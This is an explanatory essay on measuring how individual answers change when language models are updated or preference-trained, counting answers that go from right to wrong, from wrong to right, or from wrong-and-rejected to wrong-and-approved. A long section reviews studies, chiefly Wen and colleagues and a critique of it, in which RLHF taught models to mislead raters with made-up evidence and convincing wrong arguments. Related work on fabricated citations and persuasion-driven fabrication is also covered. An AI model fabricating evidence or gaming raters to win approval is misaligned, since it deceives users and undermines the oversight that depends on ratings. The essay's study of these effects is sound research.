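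Separate samples cannot measure gross change, however large they are. SSRIC illustrates this with California's Field Poll, which asked different residents in 1985 and 1991 whether they favoured efforts to strengthen women's status. SSRIC constructs two tables for 1,000 imaginary people, and support rises from 674 to 725 in both. In one, all the 1985 supporters still favour the efforts in 1991. In the other, 100 supporters have become opponents and 115 opponents have become supporters. The poll cannot show which table is correct because it did not ask the same people twice.

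Researchers therefore need paired answers to find out whether the later model lost right answers that the earlier one had, whether newly approved answers were corrections or errors, and whether errors on the same questions became more convincing. Lost right answers matter particularly to existing users, who may have come to rely on them. Kallus can only give limits because no user can be in both halves of an experiment, but a developer can put the same question to both models.

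## Wrong answers that became right and right answers that became wrong

Without the raters' verdicts, a transition table has four cells instead of sixteen: items both models got right, items both got wrong, repairs (wrong answers that became right) and breakages (right answers that became wrong). Counting these requires an answer key but no raters, so evidence about them is much easier to find than a full transition table. Most of that evidence concerns model updates in general, not preference training alone.

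Research on model updates calls a right answer that became wrong a *negative flip* and a wrong answer that became right a *positive flip*. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) used the terms for image classifiers and measured negative flips as a share of all items. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, instead divide the count of negative flips by the number of items the old model got right. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) divides the count by the new model's errors, because a model that makes few errors can't have many negative flips.

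| Breakages as a share of | Example A | Example B |
|---|---|---|
| all 200 items | 4.5% | 14.5% |
| the earlier model's 100 right answers | 9% | 29% |
| the later model's 98 wrong answers | 9% | 30% |

The choice of denominator matters more when models are accurate. Suppose preference training raises a model's accuracy from 90% to 92%, while 3% of all items go from right to wrong. Those items make up about 3% of the answers that were right before training, but 37.5% of the errors after it.

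### Losses and gains after instruction tuning

Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, counted repairs and breakages for almost 30 combinations of a model and a further stage of training. They used 12 public multiple-choice benchmarks, sorted into nine groups by subject. Most models reasoned step by step before giving the letter of their answer. The researchers sampled these answers at temperature 0.6, where a model can answer the same question differently each time, so some items would have flipped without further training, as a later section discusses.

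The most relevant comparisons are between *base* models, which have had only their initial training on text, and *instruct* models, which developers then trained as assistants. From the percentages below, the researchers have subtracted an estimate of the flips that lucky guesses would cause.

| | All: lost | All: gained | Culture: lost | Culture: gained | Maths: lost | Maths: gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
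| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.8 | 11.4 | 25.3 | 3.9 | 7.3 | 19.3 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 8.5 | 10.5 | 11.7 | 7.9 | 7.7 | 18.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8.2 | 11.0 | 16.5 | 5.2 | 4.2 | 19.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 8.0 | 8.9 | 14.0 | 5.3 | 6.2 | 17.8 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 6.7 | 8.2 | 15.2 | 3.0 | 4.5 | 15.9 |

Llama's losses and gains add up to about 22%, but they nearly cancel out, so comparing its accuracy before and after training would miss most of the change. Its overall net gain was 0.6 points, less than the standard deviation of 1.0 that the paper reports for the gains alone. The larger Qwen models lost somewhat less than the smallest one. The two largest also gained less, perhaps because they had fewer wrong answers to correct.

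All five models lost more correct answers than they gained in culture, and gained far more than they lost in maths. Both results are narrower than they look. The culture category has only two tasks, one about sports and one about recommending films, so the 25.3% is weak evidence about a model's knowledge of history or customs.

Part of the maths gain of 16 to 19 points probably comes from a difference in prompts. Base models often misinterpret a bare question, so their prompts included examples with answers. On MMLU, a large set of exam-style questions that supplies seven of the nine question sets in the maths group, those examples contained no reasoning. The instruct models wrote out their reasoning before answering, which usually helps with maths.

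### The correction for lucky guesses

On a multiple-choice test, a model can guess the right answer before training and a wrong one afterwards. That counts as a breakage even though the model never knew the answer. Harmon and colleagues estimate how often this happens using only the accuracies before and after training and the number of options.

They assume that a model either knows the answer or picks one of the $k$ options at random, with equal chances. For every lucky guess there will then be about $k-1$ unlucky ones. All the wrong answers are unlucky guesses, so a model with accuracy $a$ has guessed correctly on this share of items:

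$$x = \frac{1-a}{k-1}$$

A breakage by chance needs a lucky guess from the earlier model and a wrong answer from the later one. The researchers also assume that guesses before and after training are independent, and multiply the two shares. With $a_1$ as the earlier accuracy and $a_2$ as the later one,

$$\text{chance breakage} = \frac{1-a_1}{k-1} \times (1-a_2)$$

A repair by chance needs a wrong answer first and a lucky guess second, which gives $(1-a_1) \times \frac{1-a_2}{k-1}$, the same number as for losses by chance. The correction therefore subtracts the same amount from the losses and the gains, so the difference between them doesn't change unless one would fall below zero, in which case the researchers set it to zero.

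The formula is exact when both models guess at random on a two-option test. A quarter of the items change from right to wrong and a quarter from wrong to right, and the formula subtracts 25 percentage points from each share, leaving zero.

The paper illustrates the formula with a four-option test on which accuracy falls from 80% to 70%. It puts the raw loss at 10% and the adjusted loss at about 6%. But the chance breakage is

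$$\frac{0.20}{3} \times 0.30 = 0.02$$

so the adjusted loss should be 8%. The raw loss isn't necessarily 10% either. That is the smallest loss consistent with the two accuracies, and it requires that the later model repaired nothing. With repairs, the loss could be as high as 30%.

More seriously, the formula uses the later model's error rate on all items, when it should use the rate on the items the earlier model guessed, many of which are probably hard for the later model too. Suppose a model can answer the same 60% of four-option questions before and after training, and guesses the rest. A quarter of its guesses are right, which adds 10% of the items and brings its accuracy to 70% both times. Three-quarters of those lucky guesses are wrong the second time, so 7.5% of all items go from right to wrong, but the formula subtracts only 3%. It therefore gives a loss of 4.5% and an equal gain,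 even though the set of questions the model can answer didn't change and its guesses were random and independent, as the paper assumes.

### A model that switches from B to A

The correction can fail much more badly when models don't guess at random. For example, suppose a two-option test has A as the correct answer to half the questions and B to the other half. The earlier model always answers B, and the later model always answers A.

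| | Earlier model | Later model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer is A | wrong | right | repair |
| Correct answer is B | right | wrong | breakage |

Accuracy is 50% both times, and neither model shows any knowledge of the subject. Yet every item flips, half from wrong to right and half from right to wrong. The formula subtracts 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 from each share, so it still counts a quarter of the test as forgotten and another quarter as learned.

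This also contradicts a claim in the paper. Harmon and colleagues calculate a ceiling for the loss, equal to the share of items the earlier model really knew:

$$\text{ceiling} = \frac{k a_1 - 1}{k - 1}$$

They state that the adjusted loss cannot exceed the ceiling, but here the ceiling is (2 × 0.5 − 1) / 1 = 0 and the adjusted loss is 25%.

Both of the paper's assumptions are false in this case. The models don't choose at random, and their answers are perfectly opposed instead of independent. Real models are unlikely to be so extreme, but a milder preference for one letter would distort the counts in the same way. A replication discussed in the next section found a bias towards certain answer letters.

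Changing the order of the options exposes models that always choose the same letter. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, shows each question several times with its options rotated. If researchers count a question as right only when the model chooses the correct option in every order, a model that always answers A gets every question wrong, and so does one that always answers B. Switching from always A to always B then produces no repairs or breakages, so researchers don't need a formula to remove them.

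Guessing still matters. Sheng and Lu examined five updates within the same model family. Each model always chose its most probable next word, so random sampling could not cause flips. They compared the old model's confidence in right answers that became wrong with its confidence in those that stayed right. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, they found that in 74% to 84% of random pairs with one answer from each group, depending on the update, the old model had been less confident in the answer that became wrong. Many of these answers were therefore probably guesses or close to it.

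On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the figure was only 44% to 64%, where 50% would mean that confidence was no guide. A program rarely passes a full set of tests by luck. In one HumanEval problem, *n* cars drive towards *n* others and the program has to return the number of collisions. Qwen2.5 correctly returned *n* × *n*, and Qwen3 returned *n*(*n* − 1)/2. Each of the five updates broke between 10 and 17 HumanEval solutions, out of 43 to 125 that had been correct. All five newer models were more accurate on average across the study's tasks.

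### Whether the model's knowledge changed

When a right answer becomes wrong after preference training, the model may not have lost the knowledge, even if guessing played no part in the change. The table records only whether one answer to one prompt matched the key, and a model can give the correct answer in a form that the scoring program doesn't recognise.

Harmon and colleagues found many such failures by reading the answers. Some models trained on code replied with a number when the question asked for a letter, or put the answer inside a Python program. A maths version of Qwen2.5 7B lost 21.4% and gained 6.7%. They attribute this mainly to the model following the prompt poorly, which included producing stretches of random text in several languages. For the code-reasoning models, they say the counts depend heavily on how the scoring program extracts answers.

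The clearest evidence comes from a test in which only the prompt changed. Models with extra training on code had losses that looked large with a plain chat prompt but were much smaller when the researchers put worked examples in the prompt. The prompt cannot have restored knowledge that training had erased, so at least the part of the loss that disappeared was a failure to produce the answer on request.

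When a wrong answer becomes right, training may have added the knowledge or made it easier to reach. A base model may contain the answer but ramble or misread the task. Harmon and colleagues think that much of the gain from instruction tuning comes from better use of what the model already knew. One check is to ask the earlier model again with a better prompt and no answer options to guess from. If it then answers correctly, training probably didn't add the knowledge. If it fails, the prompt may still not be good enough, so the failure doesn't show that the knowledge was absent.

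This distinction matters a great deal to developers, because a clearer prompt or a better scoring program can fix a formatting failure, while lost knowledge may require more training. It may not matter much to users, because a fact that the model retains but no longer gives when asked in the usual way is no more useful to them than one it has lost.

*Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* includes a case where right answers became wrong but the model certainly kept the knowledge. The study tested ways to get models to choose "none of the above" when a question about an image had no valid answer. One method left the model unchanged and used a separate score to overrule some of its answers. At one setting, it overruled eight right answers among 5,626 responses to answerable questions. Each counts as a breakage for the whole system, although the model itself still gave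 the right answer.

The same study also trained models to abstain, which was much more destructive. An earlier round of supervised training on example answers had corrected 57 answers and broken 29. The abstention training then lost 34 of the 57 corrected answers (60%), but only 106 of the 4,850 answers that had been right both before and after the first round (2%).

The contrast suggests that recently gained answers are fragile, but the repaired questions may just have been harder, as the paper acknowledges, since the model had already got each of them wrong once. The 60% is also quite uncertain, because the 57 answers include repeats of the same questions with the options reordered and come from only 28 groups of related images. Still, a developer who runs several stages of training has reason to build a table for each stage. A comparison of only the first and last models would miss the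 34 repairs that were made and then lost, because both models got those items wrong.

### Preference training on its own

Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 instruct models have gone through both supervised training on example answers and preference training. Their losses and gains result from the whole process, and the counts don't show how much each stage contributed.

Much of the loss in accuracy can come from the supervised stage, before preference training begins. In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) tested four models of up to 7 billion parameters on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. They tested each model before any of this training, after the supervised stage, and after preference training by reinforcement learning or DPO. Accuracy fell by an average of 25% over the whole process, mostly during the supervised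 stage. Someone comparing only the first and last models might have attributed the whole fall to preference training. The study reports only totals, so the number of right answers that became wrong at each stage is unknown.

In *FlipGuard*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2024) isolated the effect of preference training by starting from a version of Mistral 7B that had already completed supervised training. They trained it further with reinforcement learning or DPO on four datasets and compared the two versions' answers to each prompt. GPT-4 Turbo, as judge, preferred the earlier answer on 20% to 54% of prompts, depending on the dataset and method. In one reinforcement learning run on conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness, it preferred the later answer on 56% of prompts and the earlier one on 24%, so even training that worked well overall led to some answers being judged worse.

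The paper calls these cases negative flips, but they record a change in a judge's preference, not a change from right to wrong. An answer can stay correct and lose because it is less helpful, or become wrong and win because it sounds better. The judges also disagreed considerably about how many answers got worse. For one DPO model, the share was 56% according to a reward model, 40% according to GPT-4 Turbo and 24% according to Llama 3 70B. The study shows that preference training can make individual answers less appealing while improving the average, but it doesn't measure how many became incorrect.

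For preference training alone, Li and colleagues report accuracy but not item-level changes. Zhu and colleagues do report those changes, but not whether the answers were correct. A developer could measure both by grading answers to the same questions against an answer key immediately before and after the preference stage.

### Breakages that raters still approve

Breakages do the most harm when people don't notice them. Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024), in *MUSCLE*, point out that users form an idea of what a model can do and have to revise it after an update. They also count it against an update when one wrong answer replaces another, because users may have learned to work around the old mistake. But users can revise their idea of the model only after they notice a change. If the new model gives a convincing wrong answer to a question the old one answered correctly, they will go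 on trusting it.

When preference training turns a right answer into a wrong one, a user who rejects the wrong answer is inconvenienced but can look elsewhere, while a user who believes it has no reason to. In the second case the approval rate stays the same, so the developer gets no warning either. If the developer uses such users' verdicts for another round of training, the wrong answer is rewarded as much as the right one was.

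These items are in the right-approved to wrong-approved cell, which holds three items in Example A and 23 in Example B. Apparently no one has published the size of this cell after preference training. Harmon and colleagues had an answer key but no raters, and Zhu and colleagues had judges but didn't check the judges' preferences against a key. Wen and colleagues collected both correctness and verdicts, but their false positive rate leaves out answers that went from right to wrong.

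Estimating the cell by multiplying a breakage rate from one study by a false positive rate from another assumes that raters approve breakages as often as other errors, but the rate for breakages could be lower or higher. It could be lower because the earlier model answered these questions correctly, so they may be easier than average and their errors easier for raters to spot. It could be higher because Sheng and Lu's results suggest that multiple-choice breakages tend to occur where the earlier model was unsure, and people may find those questions difficult too. The later model may also have learned to argue more persuasively, whether or not it is right.

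A study that measured the cell directly would first have to rule out formatting failures. Suppose the later model gives the right answer in words, and the scoring program, which accepts only a letter, marks it wrong. A human rater sees that the answer is correct and approves it. The table would then record an approved breakage, although both the model and the rater were right. Someone should therefore read every answer in this cell before reporting its size, which is feasible because even in Example B it holds only 23 items.

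## Wrong answers that raters rejected before training and approved after it

In a newly approved error, both models got the item wrong and only the raters' verdict changed, whereas an approved breakage involves a change in correctness.

Keeping only the both-wrong items reduces the transition table to four cells. In Example A they hold 89 of the 200 items:

| Earlier model ↓ Later model → | Approved | Rejected | Earlier total |
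|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 30 | 5 | 35 |
| Rejected | 29 | 25 | 54 |
| Later total | 59 | 30 | 89 |

A study that publishes false positive rates for items answered wrong both before and after training gives only the totals of this small table. Readers can't calculate from those totals that raters newly approved 29 wrong answers.

### Same wrong answer, different argument

The original QuALITY questions have four options, so two models can both be wrong but choose different options. The later model might just have moved to a more plausible wrong option. Wen and colleagues removed this possibility by cutting each question to two options, the correct one and the wrong one with the most votes. The model had to choose an option and argue for it. If both models are wrong on a two-option question, they chose the same option, and only their arguments differ.

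In one of the study's examples, the question is whether the Belphins, beings in a science fiction story, are robots or an alien race. Both models wrongly answered that they are an alien race and quoted the story in support. A rater rejected the earlier model's argument because the quoted lines didn't show that the Belphins were not robots. The later model quoted other lines, and the rater who saw its argument wrote that it "provides the evidence needed and thus the answer is correct."

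Two programs can both fail the full test suite while one comes much closer to passing it. Wen and colleagues give pass rates for several pairs of wrong programs in which the rater rejected the program written before training and approved the one written after it. The share of tests passed rose from 0% to 26.8% in one pair and from 34.2% to 44.7% in another. In two more it fell, from 58.3% to 26.8% and from 58.1% to 32.6%. A newly approved program can therefore pass more or fewer tests than the one it replaced, but the researchers chose these pairs as illustrations, so they don't show how often each happens.

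### Three training runs

Wen and colleagues presented the study at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2025. They trained three later models, two for reading and one for programming.

Both reading runs started from the same version of Llama 2 7B. The first used a *task-specific* reward model, which learned from people's judgements of arguments about QuALITY questions. The second used a *general* reward model, which learned from 38,716 comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a website where users send a prompt to two models and choose the better answer.

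The programming run started from DeepSeek-Coder 7B. The researchers had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they instead rewarded a program if it passed the two easiest tests in its suite. They chose this rule because raters in a pilot study had mostly judged a program by running a few simple tests on it, 2.4 on average. The reward matched raters' verdicts better than true correctness did, with a correlation of 0.59 compared with 0.49. The correlation between one rater and another was 0.63.

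Only the general reward model learned from choices between answers, which is what preference training normally means. The researchers designed the programming reward to imitate human judgements, but it used none during training.

Raters worked under the conditions described earlier. The researchers chose 250 questions for each comparison. They first drew 200 that both models got right or both got wrong, in roughly equal numbers, and then 50 that only one model got right. To estimate approval and accuracy for the whole dataset, they weighted the verdicts to correct for this selection. A later section discusses how much depends on those 50 questions. The both-wrong rates are based on roughly 100 questions per comparison and don't need weighting, because every both-wrong question had the same chance of selection.

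| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval rate, in points | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Share of verdicts that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False positive rate, both-wrong items | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |
| Raters who made more mistakes on the later model | 71% | 76% | 90% |

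Correctness barely changed. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper that discusses the experiment, reports a change of −1.8 points for the general reward model. After task-specific training, raters were wrong 58.5% of the time on questions with two options, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

The two reading comparisons share an earlier model, but its false positive rate is 41.0% in one and 46.7% in the other. The rates differ because each covers only the items that both models in the comparison answered wrong, so changing the later model changes which of the earlier model's errors count. A rate computed this way describes the pair of models rather than the earlier model alone.

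Wen and colleagues also checked whether a few gullible raters could have produced the result by comparing each rater's mistakes on the two models. Most raters did worse on the later model, including nine of the ten programmers. If training had made no difference, about half should have done worse. Paired tests on the raters' error rates gave p-values of 0.003, 0.003 and 0.049. Less effort on the later model doesn't explain the result either, because raters used the full three minutes on both models' reading answers, spent slightly longer on the later model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them.

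On reading questions, more raters were 100% confident in a wrong answer after training. On programs, the increase was mainly at 75% confidence, perhaps because people who know a problem is hard hesitate to call any solution free of bugs.

### What the published rates leave open

The false positive rates are totals, so the limits from the earlier section on totals apply to them. Under the task-specific reward, for items answered wrong both before and after training, raters rejected 59.0% of the answers before training and approved 65.1% after it. The share of these items that went from rejected to approved is therefore at least 59.0 + 65.1 − 100 = 24.1% and at most 59.0%.

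| Share of both-wrong items | Rejected before | Approved after | Newly approved errors | Newly rejected errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 59.0% | 65.1% | 24.1% to 59.0% | 0% to 34.9% |
| Reading, general reward | 53.3% | 70.2% | 23.5% to 53.3% | 0% to 29.8% |
| Programming | 70.4% | 47.9% | 18.3% to 47.9% | 0% to 29.6% |

So newly approved errors certainly occurred in all three samples, which totals alone usually can't establish. The lower limits equal the rise in each rate, but the true figures are probably higher. A figure would equal its lower limit only if no wrong answer went from approved to rejected, which is unlikely because a different rater judged each answer and raters often disagree.

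If the two verdicts on a question were unrelated, newly approved errors would make up 38%, 37% and 34% of both-wrong items. These are rough upper guesses. If some questions make errors easier to spot in both models' answers, the two verdicts will tend to match and the figures will be lower. I conclude only that the first figure is more likely to be between 24% and 38% than between 38% and 59%.

The other published figures contain some information about the whole table. The approval rate counts right-approved and wrong-approved answers. The share of wrong verdicts counts wrong-approved and right-rejected ones. Adding the two counts every right answer once and every wrong-approved answer twice, so

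$$\Delta_{\text{wrong-approved}} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{approval}} + \Delta_{\text{wrong verdicts}} - \Delta_{\text{accuracy}}}{2}$$

For the general reward model, approved wrong answers rose by (9.4 + 7.4 + 1.8) / 2 = 9.3 points, which accounts for nearly all of the 9.4-point rise in approval. In the programming run, if accuracy stayed exactly level, wrong answers account for the entire rise. In the task-specific run, again assuming level accuracy, approved wrong answers rose by 10.8 points while approved right answers fell by 4.8, so the 6-point rise in approval understates the increase in approved wrong answers.

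The formula doesn't separate newly approved errors from breakages that raters accept.

Filling in all sixteen cells requires the raters' verdicts for each question, but the paper reports only rates. The study's page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, is titled *Language Model Learns to Mislead Humans via RLHF* and holds the trained programming model but no ratings. The researchers also have a public code repository, which is the next place to look. Anyone with the programming models from before and after training could rerun the problems and count the answers that changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong, but the verdicts would have to come from the original records or new raters.

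### From approved errors to a claim about training

Wen and colleagues conclude that preference training can teach a model to mislead people, without anyone intending it. Getting there from a rise in approved errors takes five premises:

1. The answer key is right, so the approved answers really are wrong.
2. Raters were as strict with the later model as with the earlier one.
3. The rise is too large to be chance.
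4. Preference training caused it.
5. The later answers were more persuasive, and not closer to being right.

#### The key and the raters

Mistakes in the key could explain only a small part of the rise on reading questions. The new annotators' majority vote disagreed with the QuALITY key on 6.5% of questions. Even if the key was wrong on all of those and on the same share of both-wrong items, and raters rejected every affected answer before training and approved every one after it, key errors would account for 6.5 points of a rise of about 24. This problem is less likely with programs. A correct program can fail a faulty test, but test suites more often err by passing programs with bugs, and those programs never enter the both-wrong group.

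Raters differ from one another. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes an analysis of PRISM, a collection of people's ratings of chatbot answers, in which identical content received ratings across the entire scale. Disagreement this wide would move many individual items between approved and rejected, but it wouldn't raise the overall approval rate unless the more lenient raters judged more of the later model's answers. Random assignment makes a large imbalance of that kind unlikely, at least with 35 raters. It is more likely with only ten programmers, although comparing each rater with themselves helps.

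The totals give another reason to doubt that leniency was the cause. More lenient raters would ordinarily approve more right answers as well as more wrong ones, but approved right answers rose by only 0.1 points under the general reward model and fell under the task-specific one. This evidence isn't decisive, since the model may have been right about different questions before and after training.

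Checking whether the rise is too large to be chance requires paired tests and reruns of the same model, which later sections cover.

#### Whether the reward was the cause

Reinforcement learning might make wrong answers more convincing whatever the reward is. To test this, Wen and colleagues trained control models on true correctness instead, rewarding a reading answer only if it matched the key and a program only if it passed every test. People then rated the results on 160 of the 250 questions.

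Accuracy rose. Approval rose slightly on one task and fell on the other, and the false positive rate increased much less than it had under the original rewards. This is good evidence that the reward affected the results, and shows that the training code could improve accuracy when accuracy was rewarded.

The control is not quite a like-for-like comparison. A model that gets more questions right leaves a different and probably harder set of questions that are answered wrongly both before and after training, so the two false positive rates are measured on different questions. The study also counts "unsure" as rejection. On the reading task, the control model got no reward for its explanations, which were unconvincing, and many raters chose "unsure". The lower rate therefore partly reflects raters who couldn't tell whether an answer was right.

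Few studies have a control of this kind. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) gave 900 questions to models from before and after various stages of post-training and found that fabricated citations rose from 4.8% to 56.7%. A simple preference model that used only surface features of the citations, not whether the works existed, scored the post-trained output higher 86% of the time. Naboulsi still concludes only that reward might be the cause, because the models may have been following the instruction to cite something. He writes that proving it would take an experiment that changes the reward during training, as the control run does.

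*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) tests the mechanism more directly by rewarding models purely for shifting a listener's belief. After 100 training steps against stubborn listeners, the number of made-up claims per conversation rose from about one to more than six on a test set drawn from Old Bailey trials. Ordinary preference training rewards persuasion only to the extent that raters confuse it with quality, so it should increase fabrication less, but these figures don't show how much less.

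#### Persuasive or closer to right

If a model answers a two-option reading question wrongly both before and after training, it has chosen the same option, so the later answer is no closer to right. That doesn't settle whether the argument for it became more misleading. Wen and colleagues found that both models made up evidence, but the earlier model's inventions were sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical. The earlier model also contradicted itself, in one case defending option A at the start and option B at the end. Learning only to write a consistent paragraph would make a model's wrong answers more convincing. I think this probably explains some of the rise in approval, but the published rates can't separate it from the effect of better fabrication.

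Other experiments confirm that an argument can change people's verdict on the same answer. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2026) collected 3,000 human judgements of how plausible various answers to common-sense questions were. Average ratings went up when people read a model's argument for an answer and down when they read one against it. Almost everyone is qualified to judge common-sense questions, so lack of expertise can't fully explain the effect. In a randomised trial, MIT Media Lab's *Deceptive Reasoning by AI Can Amplify Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) found that deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs about misinformation more often than honest ones did.

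This premise is weakest for programs. Rewarding the model for passing the two easiest tests pushes it towards programs that work on easy inputs, and such a program is better than one that fails everywhere. In the researchers' cinema-queue example, the program has to decide whether a clerk who starts with no money can give everyone change. The rater quickly saw that the program written before training would crash on certain inputs. The program written after training avoided that mistake and passed all five of the rater's tests, but it was still wrong. It is hard to say whether the model had learned to hide errors or to stop making the obvious ones.

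Wrong programs from the later model had fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow, which made their logic harder to read and left raters relying on their own tests. A sensible next step would be to divide the newly approved programs into those that pass more of the full test suite than the earlier model's programs for the same problems and those that pass fewer. Only the second group is clear evidence that approval rose while quality fell.

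### What was wrong with the reading experiment

The most serious objections concern how Wen and colleagues trained the reading models. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), set out to build on the study and began by rerunning its code. They accept that training on human feedback can create incentives to mislead, but dispute that this experiment shows it happening under standard practice.

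In reruns by Chandna and colleagues, each trained model gave the same letter about 98% of the time. That letter was A in some runs and B in others. The released starting model already answered B in 88.5% of cases.

The likely reason was that the model couldn't see most of the text. QuALITY passages average about 5,000 tokens, and the training code cut them to 482. The critics gave GPT-4o the full and shortened passages and asked whether the shortened one still contained enough to settle the question. According to the longer online version of the critique, GPT-4o judged the shortened passage insufficient in 88.6% of training examples and 86.4% of validation examples. Its judgments were reasonable evidence, though not perfect, since it answered 95% and 92% of the same questions correctly from the full text.

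The reward model had less information. During training it received the question, the two options and the model's argument, but not the passage, so it could not check quotations and could score the argument only on how plausible it sounded.

If both models answer B nearly every time, the reading items they both get wrong are mostly those where the correct answer happens to be A, not questions they misunderstood. The comparison of verdicts is still valid, because raters read two arguments for the same wrong option and believed the later one more often. But the later model learned to write those arguments under conditions where it often could only make something up, and nothing could penalise it for doing so.

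Chandna and colleagues then repaired the set-up for the general reward model. They made three changes:

- The model and the reward model both received the full passage.
- Llama 3.1 8B replaced Llama 2 7B, whose context window was too short for many passages.
- The model reasoned before giving its answer, where the original had answered first, and the reward model got a more detailed prompt.

Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original it had gone from about 52% to about 50%. The model could find right answers and the reward model could recognise them, so training mostly taught the model to answer correctly.

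They also tried the new model and prompts with the passages cut again and withheld from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the text clearly explains most of the gain. But the pattern they call reward hacking, in which reward rises while accuracy falls, didn't return. This conflicts with their summary, which attributes the reward hacking entirely to the missing text. The change of model or prompt must have contributed to its disappearance.

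Their definition also fits newly approved errors poorly, because reward can rise and raters could approve many more wrong answers while accuracy stays at 50%. In the original experiment, accuracy fell by less than two points, and the result would have been no less worrying if accuracy had stayed level.

#### The reply

In the longer version, Wen and colleagues answer that they included the flaws in the reward by design. They used a reward model without access to the passage to simulate people who have too little time to check every answer against a long article. They never prompted the model to deceive, trained it on deceptive examples or rewarded it specifically for deceiving people. They add that popular training software commonly cuts long inputs, and that companies with less computing power than the leading laboratories may face the same problem.

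The reply is convincing on intention. Nobody asked these models to fool anyone, and a reward model that can't see the passage has a different weakness from a hurried reader. The reply is much less convincing as a defence of the paper's claim that the set-up was standard. A reader with three minutes can look up one quotation. The critics point out that in the earlier debate experiments Wen and colleagues cite, judges without the passage had other help, such as a tool that marked genuine quotations.

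Chandna and colleagues are not quite right that the paper never mentions these choices. A table in its appendix shows that the reward model's inputs didn't include the passage. But the table also omits the passage from the language model's inputs, even though that model saw the beginning of it, so few readers could have worked out what had happened. The control run also casts some doubt on their claim that the model had no way to learn to be right, because training on true correctness raised accuracy on the reading task. If that run used the same shortened passages, the model could learn something from them, and the bigger problem was probably that the reward model didn't see the passage.

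#### What survives

The critics did not repeat any of the human ratings, so the verdicts that Wen and colleagues collected stand. So do the limits calculated from them, which show that at least 23.5% of both-wrong reading items became newly approved errors in each reading comparison. The critique undermines the fourth premise as a claim about preference training in general. The reading runs support the narrower claim that a model will learn to win approval for errors when its reward can't distinguish a true argument from a plausible one. Such rewards exist, particularly for specialist questions that raters can't check, but a developer would normally try to avoid them.

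The programming result has fewer faults. The experiment's code cut off about 30% to 35% of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, hard-to-read programs. Chandna and colleagues say they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. But neither result is a clean test of ordinary preference training. The programming reward could test programs but didn't come from human preferences, and the other result came from a preference reward that had no access to the evidence.

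### Human studies since then

Later experiments support parts of the argument but don't repeat the both-wrong comparison. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compares models before and after preference training. After training, evaluators gave more than 80% of answers the top rating, a 48% increase, and empty rhetoric, unverified claims and two other kinds of misleading language became more common on a shopping benchmark. These totals for satisfaction and style don't show whether an answer that gained a top rating was right, or how the answer to the same question was rated before training.

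*Alignment Tampering*, presented at ICML in 2026, offers a plausible explanation of how ratings could lead to errors. People choose the response they prefer but don't say why. If they choose a response for its polish and it is also biased, their choice rewards the bias too. The researchers found that several common training methods amplified such biases. The same could happen with false claims, though this extrapolates from bias to error.

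*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) suggests that people only partly learn to distrust a model that keeps winning approval for errors. Participants whose assistant argued for wrong answers came to rate it as unreliable, at 2.5 out of 7 compared with 4.1 for a helpful one, but it still persuaded them 61% of the time on the final trial, significantly more than chance. The experiment had no training stage, so it can't show that preference training makes the problem worse. But it suggests that experience would do little to protect blinded raters, who can't tell which model they are dealing with.

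In the missing experiment, people would rate both models' answers to the same questions in the repaired reading set-up, where accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. At those accuracies, both models can be wrong on at most 28% of questions, so finding 100 such questions would take at least 358, or about 700 if the two models' errors were unrelated. The study could find that the trained model makes far fewer errors but that raters approve a larger share of them, which would make the remaining errors harder for a developer to catch.

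## Changes that appear without any training

If a developer ran the earlier model twice on the same questions and gave both sets of answers to raters, some items would change state even though the model had not changed. The model may pick different words the second time, the hardware may round its calculations differently, another rater may reach a different verdict, or the scoring program may give the same answer a different mark. These differences also arise when a developer compares a model before and after preference training, so training does not cause some of the repairs, breakages and newly approved errors in any transition table.

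### Sampling and rounding

A setting called *temperature* controls how often a language model picks a word other than the most probable one. At temperature zero it always takes the most probable word, so in theory it gives the same answer every time.

A model's answers sometimes change between runs without any training. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, tested Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 25,282 items from six benchmarks, then ran exactly the same command again. Between the two runs, 163 right answers became wrong and 168 wrong answers became right, which is 1.31% of the items. All but three of these changes were in a set of 5,000 hard maths problems. Other changes that should have made no difference had a larger effect. Using different software to run the model changed 2.8% of items, using an older type of chip changed 2.7%, and using one chip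 instead of eight changed 2.4%.

The cause is rounding. Computers usually store a model's intermediate results as 16-bit numbers, and adding three rounded numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. The order can depend on the hardware, or on which other requests the computer is processing at the same time. A tiny difference can change which of two almost equally probable words the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards depends on that word. This has many chances to happen in a long maths solution, which may be why nearly all the changes were there.

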